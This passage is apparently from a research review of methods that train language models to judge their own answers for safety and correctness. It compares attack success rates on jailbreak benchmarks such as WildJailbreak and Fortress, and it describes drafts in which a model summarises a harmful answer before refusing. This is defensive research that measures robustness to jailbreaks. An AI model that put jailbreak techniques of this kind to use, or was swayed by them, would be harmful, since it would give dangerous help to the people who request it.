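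Adding reinforcement learning with GRPO lowered the 8B model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 80.0 percent after SInternal alone to 60.0 percent. The model that started from STAR-1 also ended at 60.0 percent, so the drop does not seem to come from the verification training. Zhang and colleagues give no F1 scores for models trained with both SInternal and GRPO, so it is unclear whether the models kept their improved judgement while they learned to answer more safely.

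### Critiques and verdicts

Zhang and colleagues retrained the 14B model without the critiques or without the verdicts. The table shows the ASR on StrongREJECT's plain requests, on WildJailbreak and on Fortress, a set of adversarial requests about national security and public safety.

| Training of the 14B model | StrongREJECT | Fortress | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 52.6% | 44.4% |
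| Verdicts only | 2.9% | 46.8% | 22.4% |
| Critiques only | 7.3% | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| Critiques and verdicts | 0.6% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

Training on verdicts alone made the model refuse most plain requests and halved its attack success rate on WildJailbreak, but it barely helped on Fortress. Training on critiques alone gave almost the full benefit on both sets of jailbreaks. Most of the improvement in the model's answers therefore came from learning to explain why an answer is harmful, and the verdict added little except on plain requests.

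Training on critiques may make a model safer for reasons other than learning to verify. The critiques are safety reasoning by a much stronger model, Claude, and imitating such reasoning might help whether or not it concerns a finished answer. Leaving out the written reasoning also made STAR-1 less effective for reasoning models. An experiment to isolate the effect of judging answers would need a second group of models trained on Claude's reasoning about the requests alone.

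In another test, the researchers swapped the training data of the 7B and 8B models, so that each learned from critiques of the other's answers. Their ASRs on WildJailbreak were six percentage points higher than with critiques of their own answers, at 27.6 percent for the 7B model and 19.6 percent for the 8B model. Both rates are still far below those of the original models, so most of the benefit does not depend on a model judging its own answers. The wording of the rules made even less difference, as the 14B model's ASR on WildJailbreak stayed at 6.8 percent when the researchers replaced the specification with the 14 categories of Llama Guard 4.

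### Whether models check themselves while answering

Zhang and colleagues propose that a model trained to verify starts to check its own answers as it reasons. Their evidence is GPT-4o's reading of the models' chains of thought on WildJailbreak. The share of the 14B model's responses that contained safety reasoning rose from 16.0 percent before training to 50.4 percent after SInternal, and nearly all the responses with such reasoning were safe. Their figures also allow a split of the safe responses:

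| 14B model | Safe, with safety reasoning | Safe, without it | All safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 14.4% | 30.4% |
| After STAR-1 | 27.2% | 32.4% | 59.6% |
| After SInternal | 50.0% | 28.8% | 78.8% |

Most of SInternal's gain is in responses with visible safety reasoning, as the explanation predicts. But responses without any also became safer, with the share that were safe rising from 17 percent for the original model to 58 percent after SInternal. Something other than a visible check must account for that part of the improvement, unless the model had become better at choosing which requests needed one.

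Checking is correlated with safe answers but may not cause them. A model that has recognised a harmful request may both mention the risk and refuse, in which case the reasoning could be a by-product of the decision. Zhang and colleagues did not remove the safety reasoning from a response to see whether the answer changed.

GPT-4o's instructions also defined verification loosely, to include any reasoning that recognised a risk or considered harmful consequences, even if the model never examined an answer. In one published example, a user asks for a persuasive speech in favour of eating disorders, supposedly for a screenplay. The model considers the harm that such content could do and decides to refuse before drafting any of the speech, which is closer to judging the request than to verifying an answer.

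The smaller models fit the explanation less well. In the 8B model, safety reasoning rose only from 26.8 to 36.8 percent of responses, while safe responses rose from 20.8 to 65.2 percent. STAR-1 produced almost the same result, with 35.2 percent of responses showing safety reasoning and 64.8 percent safe. The figures for the original 8B model cannot all be right. If 98.5 percent of the responses with safety reasoning were safe, those alone would make up 26.4 percent of all responses, more than the 20.8 percent reported as safe.

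Another measurement by Zhang and colleagues suggests that SInternal changed how the model continues harmful text, even without an explicit check. They used Qi and colleagues' divergence measure, which compares two models' predictions at each position in a harmful answer. SInternal moved the predictions further from the original model's than the other methods did, and the difference persisted beyond the opening words, but a larger divergence does not by itself mean a safer continuation.

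### The parallel in mathematics

Mathematics provides a cleaner test of transfer, because a program can check whether a final answer matches the known one. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models in two ways, both with GRPO. Four of the researchers also worked on SInternal, so the two studies are not fully independent.

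The researchers trained two versions of each model, rewarding one for solving problems and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were correct. At every step, the second version wrote new solutions, and the researchers selected equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones for it to judge. It was given no critiques from a stronger model to imitate, so any improvement in its solving could not have come from copying one.

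Chen and colleagues then measured how accurately each version judged solutions written by another model, and how many problems it solved on average across six benchmarks.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging accuracy, original model | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
| Judging accuracy, trained to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Judging accuracy, trained to judge | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| Problems solved, trained to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
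| Problems solved, trained to judge | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |

Training to solve changed judging accuracy by +0.37, −4.63 and +4.38 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Training to judge raised it by 16.73, 5.87 and 5.04 points.

Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems does not make a model better at judging answers. Their 7B result weakens that claim, because training this model to solve improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge. The advantage of training to judge also shrank from about 16 points in the smallest model to less than one point in the largest. Larger models might learn to judge from solving alone, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

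In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B to solve mathematics problems and asked it how confident it was in each of its solutions. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 65.0 to 78.0 percent, but the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.67 to 0.61. Some of this fall may be because the mistakes that remained after training were harder to spot.

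Tan and colleagues also trained a version that earned a second reward for its stated confidence $\hat{c}$:

$$R_{\text{conf}} = 1-(\hat{c}-r)^2$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the solution is correct. This version reached an AUROC of 0.84 and solved 79.1 percent of the problems, so learning to judge did not come at the expense of solving.

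Chen and colleagues also found that models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. This may be partly because training to solve barely helped the smallest model. When that model answered each problem repeatedly and took the most common answer, it scored 52.2 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark before training, 54.2 percent after training to solve and 55.2 percent after training to judge. For the 7B model, the difference between the two kinds of training also varied widely by benchmark, which the averages don't show. The model trained to judge did better on three benchmarks, but it scored 11.7 percent on the 2025 AIME problems, against 18.1 percent for the model trained to solve.

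The models trained to judge did reason differently. The 7B version used about a quarter as many tokens per problem as the version trained to solve. Chen and colleagues also inserted deliberate errors into partly written solutions and had the models continue them. The version trained to judge recovered from the errors significantly more often than the others. This is better evidence of self-checking than a count of how often a model mentions a risk, because the model can succeed only by overcoming the error.

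Transfer from judging to answering may also be easier in mathematics than in safety. Checking a solution often involves working through the problem again, so a model that learns to judge also practises solving. But when a model labels an answer about tracing a witness's address as "unsafe", it doesn't practise writing a better one.

Combining the two kinds of training gave small further gains. When Chen and colleagues alternated between training to solve and training to judge, the three models solved an average of 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 percent of problems, 1 to 2.5 percentage points more than with training to solve alone. Training on both objectives at every step was less effective, and the 7B model did worse than when trained only to solve.

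### Drafting an answer and then checking it

If self-checking makes answers safer, developers can train a model to do it explicitly each time. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Answer-Then-Check. In its hidden reasoning, the model first summarises the answer it would give in one to five sentences, even if the request is harmful. It then compares the summary with the safety rules and writes either a full answer or a refusal. The idea is that a jailbreak can disguise the purpose of a request, but the harm becomes obvious once the model has summarised its answer.

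The training set has 80,426 examples. An uncensored model wrote the harmful drafts, and other models summarised them and explained which rule they broke. After training on these examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers to 95.8 percent of StrongREJECT requests, up from 65.3 percent, averaged over the plain requests and seven kinds of jailbreak. Ordinary fine-tuning on 262,000 WildJailbreak examples reached only 84.9 percent. These scores come from the HarmBench classifier, which, unlike Llama-Guard, was not used in training. Over-refusal fell slightly. In Qwen2.5-7B, as few as 500 examples gave much of the benefit.

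Cao and colleagues also made their own version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about the rules without drafting an answer first. Llama-Guard classified 90.0 percent of this model's answers to two kinds of jailbreak as safe, compared with 93.3 percent for Answer-Then-Check. Reasoning about safety in some form seems to provide most of the benefit, and checking a draft adds a few points at most.

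It is also unclear how much the check depends on the draft. Cao and colleagues kept harmful requests only if the draft was unsafe, and harmless requests only if it was safe. The draft was therefore unsafe exactly when the request was harmful, so a model could learn to give the correct verdict without reading the draft. SInternal's paired answers rule out this shortcut for harmful requests.

The drafts give some evidence of what the check does. After supervised training, they averaged 0.79 out of 1 for safety across plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak, while the final answers averaged about 0.95, so the model evidently wrote many unsafe drafts and then withheld them. On plain requests the drafts scored only 0.62, but the original model already refused almost all of these requests without a check, so recognising the request could explain those refusals.

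Training a version with GRPO, which also rewarded safe drafts, raised the average draft score to 0.995. The final answers became safer still, but the check then had almost no unsafe drafts to catch. Cao and colleagues did not test whether any of their models became better at judging answers from other sources.

### Learning answers and verdicts together

Training answers and verdicts at the same time creates a further problem, because a model that stops writing unsafe answers also stops producing examples of them to judge. Tan and colleagues, who work at Meta, met this problem in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model continued passages from web documents that contained unsafe material, then wrote a critique and a verdict on its own continuation. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored several continuations of each passage for safety and quality. The training loss has two parts:

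$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(c)$$

The first part is a preference loss that makes the best continuation more likely than the worst. The second, which has a weight $\omega$ of 5, trains the model to imitate the judge's critique $c$ of each. SDGO, by contrast, uses a model's existing verdicts as rewards without training the verdicts themselves.

Early versions of the model learned to call almost everything safe, because more and more of the verdicts they imitated were "safe" as their continuations improved. They eventually labelled fewer than 10 percent of a balanced test set "unsafe". Tan and colleagues fixed this by training on verdicts only when one of the two continuations was safe and the other unsafe. Accuracy on the balanced set then reached about 86 percent.

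Tan and colleagues also report that, after roughly 100 training steps, the model agreed with the judge on about 89 percent of its own continuations. This figure covers only the continuations that the judge preferred, and by then the judge labelled more than 95 percent of those safe, so a model that always said "safe" would have agreed more often. The 86 percent on balanced data is the better measure of what the model had learned.

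Learning to judge seemed to make the continuations slightly safer. Across five safety tests, 94.6 percent were safe, compared with 91.1 or 92.7 percent (the paper gives both figures) for a similar method without verdicts. A more controlled comparison showed no such benefit. On the harmful XSTest requests, a model trained without verdicts ($\omega=0$) gave 52.0 percent safe responses on average, compared with 50.0 percent for the model that learned verdicts. This comparison used only one test and fewer continuations per passage in training, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

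The verdicts were much more useful for choosing between responses. In the same comparison, the researchers sampled eight responses to each request and kept the one the model rated safest. The kept response was safe 73.5 percent of the time for the model trained to give verdicts and 47.5 percent for the one that was not. With the full training, choosing responses this way raised the share of safe responses across all five tests to 98.2 percent. The share was 99.4 percent when the responses were chosen by GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 86 times larger that also graded the results.
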